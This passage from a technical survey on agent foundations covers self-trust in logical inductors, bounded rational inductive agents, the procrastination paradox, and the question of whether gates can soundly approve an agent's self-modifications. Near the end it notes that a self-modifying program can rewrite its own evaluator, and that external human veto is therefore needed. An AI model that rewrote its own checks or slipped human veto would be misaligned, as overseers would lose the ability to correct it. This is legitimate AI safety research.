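Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer took a different approach in a 2023 paper on bounded rational inductive agents. In each round, such an agent faces a set of options, picks one, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward. A hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and promises a certain reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

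- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it by following its recommendation in some rounds. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

For example, suppose an agent earns 0.6 a round and a hypothesis predicts that a different option would yield 0.8. The agent has to try that option. If it does yield 0.8, the shortfall between predicted and actual reward never grows, so the agent must eventually raise its estimate to 0.8. Since its estimates can't exceed its rewards on average, it must then earn about 0.8.

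Hypotheses here play much the same role as traders in a logical inductor. The agent does not need a conditional probability for an option it has never tried, because a high enough promise forces it to try the option.

### How errors add up and average out

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends the third theorem of Demski and colleagues by combining an agent of this kind with Bayesian logical induction. It allows small errors in Faith in Joint Argmax and in the other steps of their proof.

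Two later steps of the proof replace one description of the agent's future response with another. Let C and C′ be the agent's suppositions before and after the replacement, and let G be an event on which they coincide. For utilities between 0 and 1,

E(u | C) ≤ E(u | C′) + P(not G | C) + P(not G | C′).

This follows from the ordinary laws of probability. If, under each supposition, the agent gives a 1 per cent chance to the two descriptions picking out different responses, the replacement adds at most 0.02 to the error. The errors from each step add up, and no step multiplies an earlier error.

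To show that the shortfall disappears, the manuscript assumes that the agent faces the same decision in round after round. In each round it picks an ordinary action b for one observation and a response c for another. Each pair has a true average value w(b, c), and v is the highest of these values. The argument runs as follows:

1. For each pair, consider a hypothesis that recommends it and promises slightly less than w(b, c).
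2. In tests, the pair earns more than this on average, so the agent cannot keep rejecting the hypothesis. Its estimates eventually reach the promised value.
3. Applied to the best pair, this means that the estimates eventually come close to v or exceed it.
4. The estimates do not exceed the rewards on average, so the average reward is also at least close to v.
5. No pair earns more than v on average, so the average loss per round, compared with v, tends to zero.

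If the best value exceeds the next one by a fixed gap, each mistake loses at least that much value, so mistakes become rare. For example, with a gap of 0.1 and an average loss of 0.002, the agent picks an inferior pair in at most 2 per cent of rounds.

However, an average can tend to zero while individual errors remain large. Suppose the agent misjudges a choice by 0.5 in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and makes no other errors. By round 1,024 the average error is about 0.005, but the large errors never stop. In each such round, the agent might accept a loss of up to 0.5 to bind itself. The mistake matters little if its effect ends with the round, but one such round is enough for the agent to modify itself irreversibly. Demski and colleagues also point out that an agent cannot learn how good permanent modifications are, since it never sees all their consequences.

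A more serious gap in the manuscript's use of the result is that it treats the agent's loss compared with v as the shortfall in Faith in Joint Argmax, but these are different quantities. The earlier agent that gave its own mistake a probability of 0.1 may in fact always choose L and l, and so lose nothing, while its doubts still make it willing to give up 0.6 to bind itself. Closing the gap requires the agent's beliefs about its own choices to become accurate too, which good results do not guarantee.

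### What the inductor has to get right

The manuscript calls its requirements the Minimal Condition for Rationality. The condition covers only statements that matter to the decision, such as comparisons between the values of two pairs. First, the agent's probabilities for these statements must match how often the statements turn out to be true, including within any subset of rounds that the agent could pick out with its limited computation. Second, the rewards the agent sees in rounds with a given pair must average out to that pair's true value.

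The first part is reasonable to expect of a logical inductor. If the event "not G" happened more often than its price implied, a trader could exploit the market by repeatedly betting a small fraction of its wealth on that event. The second part depends on the environment, because calculation can't help if rewards have no stable average.

The manuscript also claims that both parts are necessary, but its argument for this is weaker because it assumes that a failure affects a positive fraction of rounds. If the agent misjudged a pair that it chose in only a vanishing fraction of rounds, its average result would not change.

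The proof also depends heavily on two further assumptions. The first is that the constraints on large sentences from Demski and colleagues are enough to let the agent apply what it has learned to suppositions about its own actions, which Demski and colleagues only conjectured. The second is that the main lemma applies to all ordinary actions, since the sum of errors takes the worst case over them. But the lemma covers only suppositions whose probability stays above zero in the limit, and an agent that settles on one action gives the others a limiting probability of zero. The problem of actions never taken therefore remains in this part of the proof.

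### An action that is better in every column

The same problem is easiest to see in a numerical case from *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*. The agent chooses between two actions now and two responses later:

| | response 1 | response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| action A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| action B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Action A is better than B by 0.1 whichever response follows. But if the agent believes it would give response 2 after A and response 1 after B, it rates A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, so it chooses B. A self-modifying version of A that forced response 1 would be worth 0.9, so the agent would give up as much as 0.1 to modify itself. Since it never chooses A, it never finds out which response would follow.

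Such a correlation does not always cause harm. In another example in the manuscript, the better action earns 0.9 if the first response follows and 0.8 otherwise, while the worse action earns 0.7 or 0.6. The agent expects the first response with a probability of 30 per cent after the better action and 60 per cent after the worse one. It still rates the better action higher, at 0.83 against 0.66.

The manuscript offers three ways to deal with the harmful cases.

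The problem disappears if we assume that the agent's beliefs about the later response do not depend on its present action. If the agent assigns probability q to response 1, A is worth 0.2 + 0.7q and B is worth 0.1 + 0.7q, so A is better for every q. This is an assumption about how the agent's choices relate to one another, and the proof also needs some action to be best in every column.

One option is to **accept a restricted optimum**. The proof then requires only that the action the agent chooses be best in every column, whatever the agent believes about the other actions. The agent can check this condition itself. In the table, the agent that chooses B fails the check, so the theorem does not apply to it. An agent that limits itself to situations that pass the check has no wish to modify itself in them, but the best overall result may lie outside them.

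The agent can commit to exploring by trying every pair infinitely often, but in a shrinking fraction of rounds. It could explore in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which takes up 100 of the first 10,000 rounds. It then discovers that A followed by response 1 earns 0.9, and comes to choose that pair. The modification is worth no more than this, so the agent has no reason to want it.

The first two options both assume what the manuscript calls Action-Coordination Honesty, which requires that the action with the highest true expected utility among those available now not be a self-modifying one. This is almost what the theorem is supposed to prove, because if the estimates also approach the true values, it follows immediately that the agent's preference for modifying itself vanishes on average.

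The result that uses exploration is the strongest of the three because it avoids the assumption and places no conditions on the table. Exploration also eases Diffractor's conflict, because exploratory rounds make up a vanishing share of the total and so do not affect the average. Fine-Grained Fairness lets the agent learn a modification's value without trying it, by giving the response the modification would have forced.

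But exploration requires the decision to recur with stable payoffs, so it can't help an agent that chooses only once. The agent must also survive trying every pair of responses, so no combination can be fatal. The learner also picks both responses together in each round, which is closer to UDT 1.1 than to UDT 1.0.

### One response and one set of prices

The extended theorems still cover only modifications that change exactly one response, and they use the same prices from the same round to value the modified and the unmodified agent. The manuscript presents this use of the same prices as an advantage, because the agent acts on its prices directly and so needs no beliefs about their accuracy and no separate assumption of self-trust. But it also means the theorems never compare the agent's judgement with that of a successor that has thought for longer or learned different things.

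The manuscript leaves open the case of a successor with its own inductor, and therefore its own prices. It suggests that the parent might tell the successor which comparisons matter and what standard its beliefs about them must meet, without predicting the successor's actions. It refers here to Demski's September 2025 follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which any action may disrupt the agent's computation. Such an agent has to weigh the risk of disruption in everything it does, because avoiding a list of labelled actions is not enough to keep it safe.

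Demski has also proposed to study directly when one logical inductor should trust another, with one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other the progress of AI (MATS's *Abram Demski*, a project description for a research mentoring programme). The self-trust theorem does not answer this question because it compares prices from a single market.

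## Testing self-trust on a task that can be postponed forever

An agent can leave a job to a successor it has no wish to modify, and the job may still never get done. A test for this problem uses an infinite sequence of agents, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, each of which can press a button or leave it alone. Each agent gains 1 if it or any later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. It makes no difference who presses it or when, so each agent would rather leave it to the next. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2013 as the procrastination paradox.

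### Waiting by proof

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, apply the test to agents that rely on proofs. Each agent waits if it can prove that a later agent will press, and otherwise presses. If it trusts its successor's proofs, it can reason as follows:

1. The next agent will either press or have a proof that a later one will.
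2. Whatever the next agent proves is true.
3. So if I wait, someone will still press.

The agent therefore waits. All the others reason in the same way, so nobody ever presses.

Line 2 requires a kind of trust that, by Löb's theorem, a consistent theory cannot have in its own reasoning. An agent that uses standard set theory therefore cannot complete the argument, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares say that the Löbian obstacle is in this sense how set theory solves the paradox, and they warn that removing the obstacle could bring the paradox back. The informal argument requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning, which need not consist of proofs.

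### Waiting by oracle

Jessica Taylor's post *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* restates the problem for agents with a reflective oracle, which answers questions about the output probabilities of machines that consult it. Let O(M, p) be 1 if the oracle answers yes to "does M output 1 with probability above p?" and 0 if it answers no. Taylor uses two machines for each agent:

Aₙ = 1 − O(Bₙ₊₁, 1)

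Bₙ = a random bit with the same distribution as "Aₙ or Bₙ₊₁"

Aₙ outputs 1 if agent n presses, and Bₙ is meant to output 1 if agent n or a later one presses. (The post gives the threshold in the first line as 0, but its explanation requires 1.) If Bₙ₊₁ outputs 1 with probability below 1, the oracle must answer no, and agent n presses. If the probability is exactly 1, the oracle may give either answer, so agent n may press or not. Either choice suits its goal, since it gains nothing by pressing if a later agent is certain to.

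Bₙ might never stop if it ran the later agents one after another, so it queries the oracle on whether "Aₙ or Bₙ₊₁" outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then flips a coin. On heads it outputs the oracle's answer. On tails it repeats the query with a threshold of 3/4 if the answer was yes or 1/4 if it was no, and so on. This takes two flips on average and gives the right distribution.

Let aₙ and bₙ be the probabilities that Aₙ and Bₙ output 1. The definitions then amount to two rules:

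- aₙ = 1 if bₙ₊₁ < 1, and aₙ can be anything if bₙ₊₁ = 1
- bₙ = 1 − (1 − aₙ)(1 − bₙ₊₁)

It follows that bₙ = 1 for every n. If bₙ₊₁ is 1, the second rule makes bₙ equal to 1. If bₙ₊₁ is below 1, agent n presses, so bₙ is again 1. The rules then place no restriction on the aₙ, so it is possible that every agent presses, that only agent 5 does, or that none do.

To see that the last case is consistent, suppose the oracle answers yes to every agent's query, which it may do because the probability equals the threshold. Every agent then waits. When Bₙ queries the oracle about "Aₙ or Bₙ₊₁", it answers yes for 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, so Bₙ outputs 1. These answers are correct because Bₙ₊₁ also outputs 1. The existence theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues lets us fix all these answers in advance and still complete the oracle.

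The oracle is right about every machine. Each Bₙ outputs 1 because the next one does, even though no agent presses the button. The agents' mistake is to treat Bₙ's output as evidence about the button. A machine that checks the agents directly, by running Aₙ, Aₙ₊₁ and so on until one outputs 1, has the same problem. If no agent presses, the machine never halts, and the oracle may treat it as outputting 1.

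With Taylor's definitions, the failure is possible but not inevitable. A small penalty for pressing makes things worse. Suppose the penalty is 0.01, so agent n presses if bₙ₊₁ is below 0.99 and waits if it is above. The same two cases show that every bₙ is at least 0.99. An agent can therefore press only if the next agent's b is exactly 0.99 and the oracle answers at random. But any chance of pressing raises the agent's own b above 0.99, which makes all earlier agents wait. So at most one agent in the infinite row has any chance of pressing. All the agents after it wait, each relying on a probability of at least 0.99 that a later agent will press.

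### Waiting under the reflection principle

According to Fallenstein and Soares, the paradox affects the self-describing distribution of Christiano and colleagues in almost the same form as it affects proof-based systems. They cite a 2014 note by Fallenstein for the proof. Taylor explains that this proof, unlike Bₙ, does not define "someone presses later" recursively.

A short argument of this kind needs only coherence and the reflection principle, by which the system is certain of every true strict inequality about its own probabilities. Let Later(n) be the sentence "some agent after n presses". The diagonal lemma provides a rule for the agents such that T proves, for every n,

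Press(n) ↔ P("Later(n)") < 0.99.

There are two cases:

- If P(Later(n + 1)) is below 0.99, the system is certain of this, and so is certain that agent n + 1 presses. P(Later(n)) is then 1.
- If P(Later(n + 1)) is at least 0.99, so is P(Later(n)), because Later(n + 1) implies Later(n).

So P(Later(n)) is at least 0.99 for every n, and no agent ever meets the condition for pressing. Here the failure is inevitable, because the rule also determines what the agents do when the probability is exactly 0.99. The argument also works with a threshold of 1.

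A commenter on *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* hoped to break Fallenstein's proof by weakening what the system believes about its own reflection principle. That change would not block the argument here, which uses no such beliefs.

If P(Later(n)) is above 0.99 for every n, the system also assigns probability 1 to each individual agent waiting, yet it assigns more than 0.99 to the claim that some agent presses. This violates the Gaifman condition, which Campbell-Moore (2016) calls N-additivity in *Self-Referential Probability*. She cites a theorem that a distribution satisfies this condition exactly when it comes from a countably additive measure over models with only the ordinary whole numbers. In effect, the system assigns a high probability to a press by an agent whose number is larger than every ordinary whole number.

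Requiring N-additivity would conflict with the reflection principle, as the sentence L showed. An N-additive distribution that gives the theorems of Peano arithmetic probability 1 must also give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one 0. By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula can define such a distribution, so it cannot be limit computable either. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that definable distributions over arithmetic exist if we drop N-additivity.

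### Waiting on market prices

Nobody seems to have proved a theorem about the button for logical inductors. The self-trust theorem is about the inductor's price for a claim on a named future day, but "someone will press" doesn't specify a day. Other theorems in *Logical Induction* give a partial answer. Suppose agent n decides on day n, using that day's prices.

Suppose first that the agent on day n waits only if the price of "some agent presses after day n and by day 2n" is at least 0.99. If no agent pressed after some day, all later versions of this claim would be false, and each could be refuted in T by carrying out the market's calculation. The inductor would eventually price them near 0, so agents would press, which is a contradiction. Infinitely many agents therefore press. The same argument works for any other deadline that a program can compute efficiently.

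Suppose the agents rely on Later(n), which has no deadline. If they all wait, T cannot refute Later(n), since a refutation would lower its price and make them press. Worlds in which someone eventually presses therefore remain plausible forever, and a trader who sells Later(n) can never be sure of a profit. The known theorems do not rule out a price that stays above 0.99 while nobody presses.

The agents can avoid this by requiring more confidence as time passes, for example by waiting on day n only if the price of Later(n) is at least 1 − 1/n. If nobody pressed after day N, the price of Later(N) would tend to 1, because every Later(n) with a larger n implies it. But an inductor gives limiting probability 1 only to theorems, and Peano arithmetic does not prove that someone presses after day N if nobody does. So infinitely many of these agents press too.

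### Making the chain end

A commenter on Taylor's post compares the paradox to a recursion with no base case. Each agent relies on the next to get the job done, and nothing shows that any of them will do it. If there is a last agent, it has nobody to rely on and presses the button, so the earlier agents were right to wait. The commenter points out that the chain might end because the universe is finite, or because the first agent builds in a limit.

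If the limit applies to the trust itself, each successor must again reason in a weaker theory than its predecessor. The button needs only a milder limit, a counter that caps how many times agents may hand over this one task. Successors can then keep all their axioms, but someone has to notice beforehand that the task needs a counter.

### Making late presses count for less

According to Taylor, Benja Fallenstein suggested that utility should depend continuously on the actions, so that sufficiently late actions have little effect on it. It might then be possible to prove that agents with reflective oracles act optimally. Discounted utility is the standard example of this kind of continuity, and Leike and colleagues build discounting into the definition of their agents.

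Suppose that a press loses a tenth of its value for each agent that waits first, and that pressing costs the agent who does it 0.2. An agent that presses gets 0.8. Let dₙ be the expected value of the first press from agent n on, discounted to agent n's turn and ignoring the cost:

dₙ = aₙ + (1 − aₙ) · 0.9 · dₙ₊₁

Waiting is worth 0.9 · dₙ₊₁ to agent n. If everybody waited, dₙ would equal 0.9 · dₙ₊₁ at every step, so the values would grow along the row. If d₀ were 0.5, for example, d₇ would be about 1.05, but no value can exceed 1. Any other positive starting value would also pass 1 eventually, so every dₙ must be 0. Waiting is then worth nothing and pressing is worth 0.8, so the agents press, and the solution in which everybody waits no longer exists.

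In one remaining solution, agents 2, 5, 8 and so on press. Pressing is worth 0.8 to an agent. Agent 0 waits because agent 2's press is worth 0.81 to it, and agent 1 waits because the same press is worth 0.9 to it. If agent 2 waited, the next press would be agent 5's, which is worth only 0.729 to agent 2, so agent 2 presses. In another solution, every agent presses with probability 4/9, which makes waiting worth exactly 0.8 as well.

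A machine can sample from dₙ by running Aₙ. If agent n waits, the machine stops and outputs 0 with probability 1/10, and otherwise moves on to the next agent. It halts with probability 1 whatever the agents do, so the oracle cannot assign probability to a press that never happens. Discounting therefore has much the same effect as ending the chain of agents at a random point.

Taylor is not sure that we should want continuous utility. She asks whether a wonderful civilisation that dies after some finite time could ever be almost as good as one that lasts forever. With a discount of a tenth per step, everything after the first 100 steps counts for less than 1/37,000 of the total. A discount of a millionth per step gives the future more weight, but in the example about 223,000 agents in a row could then wait before one pressed.

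### Whether an infinite test is fair

Another commenter found the paradox hard to take seriously, because infinite situations seem unlikely and many methods of reasoning fail in them. Some of these failures don't involve trust between agents. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a reservoir that it can either tap completely or maintain for another step. Waiting longer always has a positive expected value, so an agent that believes in an infinite future waits forever and gets nothing from the reservoir.

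The reservoir has no best time to tap, though, so whatever the agent does, it could have done better. The button problem is easier because every plan in which somebody presses earns the full 1, and only waiting forever earns nothing. It seems fair to expect a good reasoner to avoid the one bad outcome. The same commenter thought the standard answer to their own doubt was that people see at once that someone has to press, even in an infinite situation, so a theory without this conclusion has not captured how people reason about such cases.

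The objection is stronger as a point about practice. Real agents that have a deadline or discount future rewards may delay, but the reason given here won't make them wait forever.

### Consistent but false

The agents who wait forever never contradict themselves. They falsely believe that the button will be pressed eventually, but no observation refutes this belief, because each day without a press is compatible with a press on some later day.

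If each case can be checked, a consistent theory that includes arithmetic cannot prove a false claim that something will never happen, because a finite calculation would refute the claim. It can, however, prove a false claim that something will eventually happen. The endless sequence of theories that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed has this defect. Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* describes a replacement in which the theories prove only true statements, but each proves merely that the next is consistent.

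This weaker trust covers claims like "up to time t, the agent does not destroy the world", for every t. Fallenstein and Soares show that it also covers comparisons between discounted sums of utility. The total value of everything after any step has a known maximum, so such a comparison is equivalent to an endless list of finite checks. An agent that discounts can therefore justify an unlimited series of rewrites. The trust does not cover "someone will eventually press", so the argument for waiting fails at its second line. An agent in this sequence may still find another proof that a later agent will press, and wait because of it. Since the agent's theory is sound, a later agent will then press.

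## Limits from finite time, chains of successors and undecidable checks

An agent that hands over to a successor has to decide at some finite time, and it usually expects that successor to hand over in turn. The successor may also reason differently from the agent, so the agent may want to check it before building it. Each of these facts limits how useful the results so far can be.

### No date by which trust is deserved

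A logical inductor's self-trust holds only in the long run, because its criterion rules out only traders who make unlimited winnings at limited risk, and finitely many days of prices can't affect whether such a trader exists. Suppose we replace an inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers. If a trader could exploit the altered market, another could exploit the original by storing the false prices in its program and trading as though it had seen them. The two traders' holdings would differ only by the trades of the first million days, whose value is bounded. Since no trader can exploit the original market, the altered one also meets the criterion.

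On day 1,000, an inductor may therefore give a claim a probability of 2 per cent conditional on later being 95 per cent confident of it. The self-trust theorem still holds for this inductor.

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* does somewhat better than the criterion requires, because it caps each trader's winnings. If the trader that enforces self-trust is thirtieth on the list and gains 9 cents a round, the inductor can repeat the mistake about 70 billion times. The cap limits the number of mistakes but not when the last one occurs. After opening a position on day n, the trader waits until day m to open another. If m is 2ⁿ and the trader starts on day 1, it closes its first five positions on days 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. A better-designed trader might correct the prices sooner.

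*Logical Induction* also proves a negative result about rates. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence A and every ε > 0, a deadline after which the price of A stays above 1 − ε if A is a theorem. We could then find out whether A is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

- a search for a proof of A
- a search for some ε and some day after the deadline on which the price of A is still 1 − ε or less

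Suppose a program could calculate the deadlines by which a theorem's price must rise to given levels. For any sentence A, it could then search both for a proof of A and for a deadline that A's price missed. If A is a theorem, only the search for a proof succeeds. If A is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the price eventually misses a deadline. The two searches together would decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do for a theory like Peano arithmetic. So no program can calculate the deadlines.

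This argument covers all sentences at once and does not rule out deadlines for some narrower class. It is an open problem how much faster an inductor could converge if it had more running time.

An agent might at least want to prove that its prices converge. Garrabrant posed the open question of whether any inductor over Peano arithmetic has limiting prices that Peano arithmetic itself proves to exist. The usual proof of convergence assumes that the theory is consistent, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

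### How doubts add up along a chain

Suppose each of 100 successors has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the chance instead starts at 1 per cent and halves with each successor, the chances add up to no more than 2 per cent. Even an endless chain then has at least a 98 per cent chance of never going wrong, whether or not the failures are independent.

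A chain of successors can be certain to fail eventually even if the doubt about each successor is smaller than the last. Suppose the kth successor goes wrong with a probability of 1/k per cent, independently of the others. The chain has an 87 per cent chance of being intact after a million steps, but it is certain to fail eventually because the sum of these probabilities grows without limit. The theorems about logical inductors guarantee only that errors tend to zero, and the tiling results for agents with limited computation guarantee this only for the average error, so neither rules out such a slow decline. If the errors themselves tend to zero, late enough handovers would make the doubts halve at each step, which would keep their sum finite. But working out how late requires knowing how fast the errors shrink, which the theorems do not establish.

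To expect the halving pattern, an agent needs an upper limit on the chance that each later generation goes wrong, given that all earlier ones went right, and these limits must have a finite sum. A record of successful handovers does not provide such limits. Suppose the agent initially considers all failure rates equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, after N handovers without a failure, the chance that the next one fails is 1/(N + 2), which is 1 per cent after 98 successes and half a per cent after 198. After 98 successes, the chance that the next 100 handovers all succeed is 99/199, or about 50 per cent, and the chance that no handover ever fails is zero.

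Testing can halve the doubt at each generation if each one runs about twice as many tests as the one before. By the same rule, the first generation needs 98 successful tests and the twentieth about 52 million. The tests also have to resemble the situations the successor will face.

Doubts do not accumulate if they all concern the same thing. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its axioms are inconsistent, and all its successors use the same axioms. Either the axioms are consistent and no successor fails for this reason, or the whole chain is unreliable from the start, so the doubt is still 1 per cent after 100 generations. Doubt therefore accumulates less in a chain of exact copies than in one where each successor has a new design. But agents build successors to improve on themselves, and every improvement can introduce a new error.

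### Trusting a different inductor

The self-trust theorem applies to prices that the same program will compute later, so it covers a copy on faster hardware as long as the copy runs the same market and differs only in reaching later days sooner.

The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* describes how much stronger an inductor's later prices are by considering only those from days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where the nth day is 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Even traders whose running time grows exponentially in n cannot exploit these prices. If one could, an ordinary trader could make the same trades on those days and do nothing on the others, since it has ample time by then. The converse fails, because a market can meet this standard on the listed days while its prices on the days in between never settle. An agent that inspects its successor at ever longer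 intervals may therefore miss much of what happens between inspections.

Now suppose the successor runs a different market over the same theory T, perhaps with the traders in another order. The two markets must eventually agree about theorems, but they can disagree almost completely about a sentence that T cannot decide. We can construct such a pair from the theorem that conditioning an inductor on a sentence gives another inductor:

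1. Let A be an undecidable sentence whose price tends to 0.5 in the market P. Suppose that the language includes ten yes-or-no statements about which T says nothing.
2. The ten statements have 1,024 possible patterns of answers, which share the 0.5 probability that A is false. For at least one pattern, the probability that it holds and A is false is therefore less than 0.0005.
3. Let B be the sentence "A is true, or the ten statements have this pattern". Conditioning P on B gives a new market Q, in which the price of A tends to at least 0.5/0.5005, or about 0.999.
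4. B has no new consequences for sentences that leave out the ten statements. For those sentences, Q is therefore an inductor over T, just as P is.

Since a program computes Q's prices, P learns to predict that Q will price A above 0.99. Conditioning on that price therefore tells P almost nothing new, and P's probability for A stays near 0.5, whereas trust would require at least 0.99. Neither P nor Q has made a mistake, and no theorem will settle their disagreement. So an inductor need not trust another inductor over the same theory about every sentence.

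A narrower kind of trust may be enough. *Local Trust* argues that people need total trust in an expert only within a single domain, such as the weather, to delegate decisions about that domain. For inductors, a natural domain is sentences that the theorem prover settles regularly. *Logical Induction* proves that if each sentence in a sequence is settled before the next comes up, the inductor's average error tends to zero. P could therefore learn from Q's record on such sentences. A proof that P comes to trust Q would have to account for the possibility that P's own prices help pick out the cases in which Q errs. A claim with no deadline, such as "someone will eventually press the button", may never be settled, so it falls outside this domain.

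Another option is to let traders hold shares in both markets. A trader could then buy A from P at 0.5 and sell it to Q at 0.999, for a profit of about 50 cents. The shares cancel whether A is true or false, so the trader takes no risk. If no such trader can exploit the pair of markets, their prices must converge. But the two agents would then effectively share one set of beliefs.

### A gate that approves modifications

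An agent could also judge each proposed modification directly, without trusting the successor's reasoning. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study whether a program can do this reliably. They treat agents as programs and let J(p) be the true quality of program p, which may be impossible to compute. Program q is a strict improvement over p if J(q) > J(p). A gate is a program that always halts and either accepts or rejects the change from p to q. It is sound if it accepts only strict improvements, and complete if it accepts all of them. A verified modification is, in effect, one that a sound gate has accepted.

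No gate is both sound and complete, even for a very simple score. Let J be 1 for programs that output 1 on input 0, and 0 for all other programs. Let p be a program that outputs 0. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program q that has access to its own code, runs the gate on the change from p to q, and does the following:

- if the gate accepts, q outputs 0, so the gate has accepted something that is not an improvement
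- if the gate rejects, q outputs 1, so the gate has rejected an improvement

Searching for an improvement is no easier than judging one. Suppose a program must pick an improvement from a list of proposals whenever the list contains one, and otherwise report that it found none. Moser and colleagues construct a list that contains a candidate q followed by endless copies of p. If the program picks q, q outputs 0; otherwise q outputs 1. The program therefore fails whatever it does, because q is a bad candidate if the program picks it and the only improvement on the list if the program picks p or nothing.

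They acknowledge that their theorem about gates is close to a restatement of Henry Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and Rice's theorem does not cover the search problem.

These are worst-case results. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A more useful sound gate accepts a change only with a proof that it is an improvement. The Gödel machine, a self-rewriting program that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, works this way. Such a gate misses infinitely many improvements, because showing that J(p) is 0 may require showing that p never halts, and no theory of the kind considered here proves every true statement that a program never halts.

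An agent that designs its own successor has no reason to write one that defies its gate. The result matters more when something else proposes the changes and can predict the gate's decisions. Hiding the gate's code makes a bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists.

### Gates that accept on high probability

Moser and colleagues extend their theorem to gates that flip coins. Suppose a gate accepts every strict improvement with probability at least 2/3 and everything else with probability at most 1/3. If the gate always halts, an ordinary program can go through all its possible coin flips and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. The program could then accept whenever that probability is at least one half, which would make it sound and complete, and this is impossible. A reflective oracle handles the contrary machine C by answering with a fair coin flip, but the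 gate cannot do the same because it would be wrong half the time, which exceeds its error limit of 1/3.

Other gates might estimate the probability that a change is an improvement and accept the change if the estimate is high. These gates are also programs that always halt, so by the theorem they cannot be both sound and complete. But such a gate only needs to be right about most of the changes it accepts, which the theorem does not rule out.

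Suppose the gate uses a logical inductor and accepts a candidate qₙ on day n if the inductor's price for "qₙ is an improvement" is at least 0.95. Suppose also that qₙ is built to be an improvement exactly when that price is below 0.95. By the paradox resistance theorem, the price tends to 0.95, and the fraction of these candidates that are improvements repeatedly comes close to 95 per cent. The prices are reasonable, but the gate accepts only candidates that are not improvements.

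A soft threshold helps here, as in the self-trust theorem. Suppose the gate's chance of accepting rises steadily from 0 at a price of 0.94 to 1 at a price of 0.96. The candidate can calculate this chance and do the opposite of the likelier decision, so it is again an improvement exactly when its price is below 0.95. The price again tends to 0.95, but the gate now accepts about half the time whether the price is just above or just below 0.95. The fraction of improvements among the accepted candidates therefore also keeps returning close to 95 per cent. The gate errs about half the time on each of these candidates, which breaks the error limit of 1/3, but its acceptances can still be mostly right in the long run.

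### Checks with a time limit

A gate can be sound and complete if the score has a time limit. Let the limited score of a program be 1 if it outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. The gate can then run both programs for T steps and compare the results. The contrary candidate no longer works because it would have to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0. Moser and colleagues show that a search can also succeed if the number of proposals and the time to generate each one are limited.

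This depends on the gate having more time than the candidate. The gate also monitors everything the candidate does within the time limit, which conflicts with the Vingean principle.

Correct checks at every step do not make a chain safe either. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs that work on a fixed set of tasks and can get an answer right quickly, get it right only after the time limit, or get it wrong. With six tasks, the series is:

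| Program | Right, in time | Right, but late | Wrong | Limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update makes one late answer fast and another wrong. A gate that uses the limited score accepts all three updates, since each one does raise that score, but the true score falls by half. This requires no self-reference or adversary, and the agent has no small doubts to add up. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with more time, which would reveal the loss once the limit exceeded the programs' delay. They leave open how fast such losses can grow if the source of the proposals adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

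### Trust over a bounded period

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, ask what a program needs to keep improving itself. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. They conjecture that self-improvement has a similar "introspection threshold". In their formal model, a program can keep modifying itself only if it can recover its own code and simulate it. Kleene's theorem provides a program that recovers its own code, simulates it for at most T steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself.

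They too find that no program can decide in general whether a change is an improvement, and they avoid the problem by evaluating only T steps. They also deal with the Löbian obstacle this way, requiring only approximate trust in the successor over those T steps. But they don't define "approximate" or prove that such trust carries over from one successor to the next. The programs in the table show that it might not, because a parent could be exactly right about each successor's first T steps while the successors' later behaviour gets steadily worse.

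Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program of this kind can reach any other program through a finite series of self-modifications. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, so it does not show what a program with a stricter evaluator would do. But the program can also rewrite its evaluator, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that a firm safety limit has to be enforced from outside the program, for example by people who can veto changes. The impossibility theorems of Moser and colleagues do not apply to a gate that relies on human input, because such a gate is not just a program.

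Finally, Zhang and colleagues consider a version of their program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. They show that it is equivalent to a Gödel machine and argue that all its changes are optimal if its axioms are consistent. But the argument needs the axioms to be sound. Consistency is not enough, as with the agents that wait forever to press the button. An agent that tried to prove its own axioms sound would face the Löbian obstacle again.
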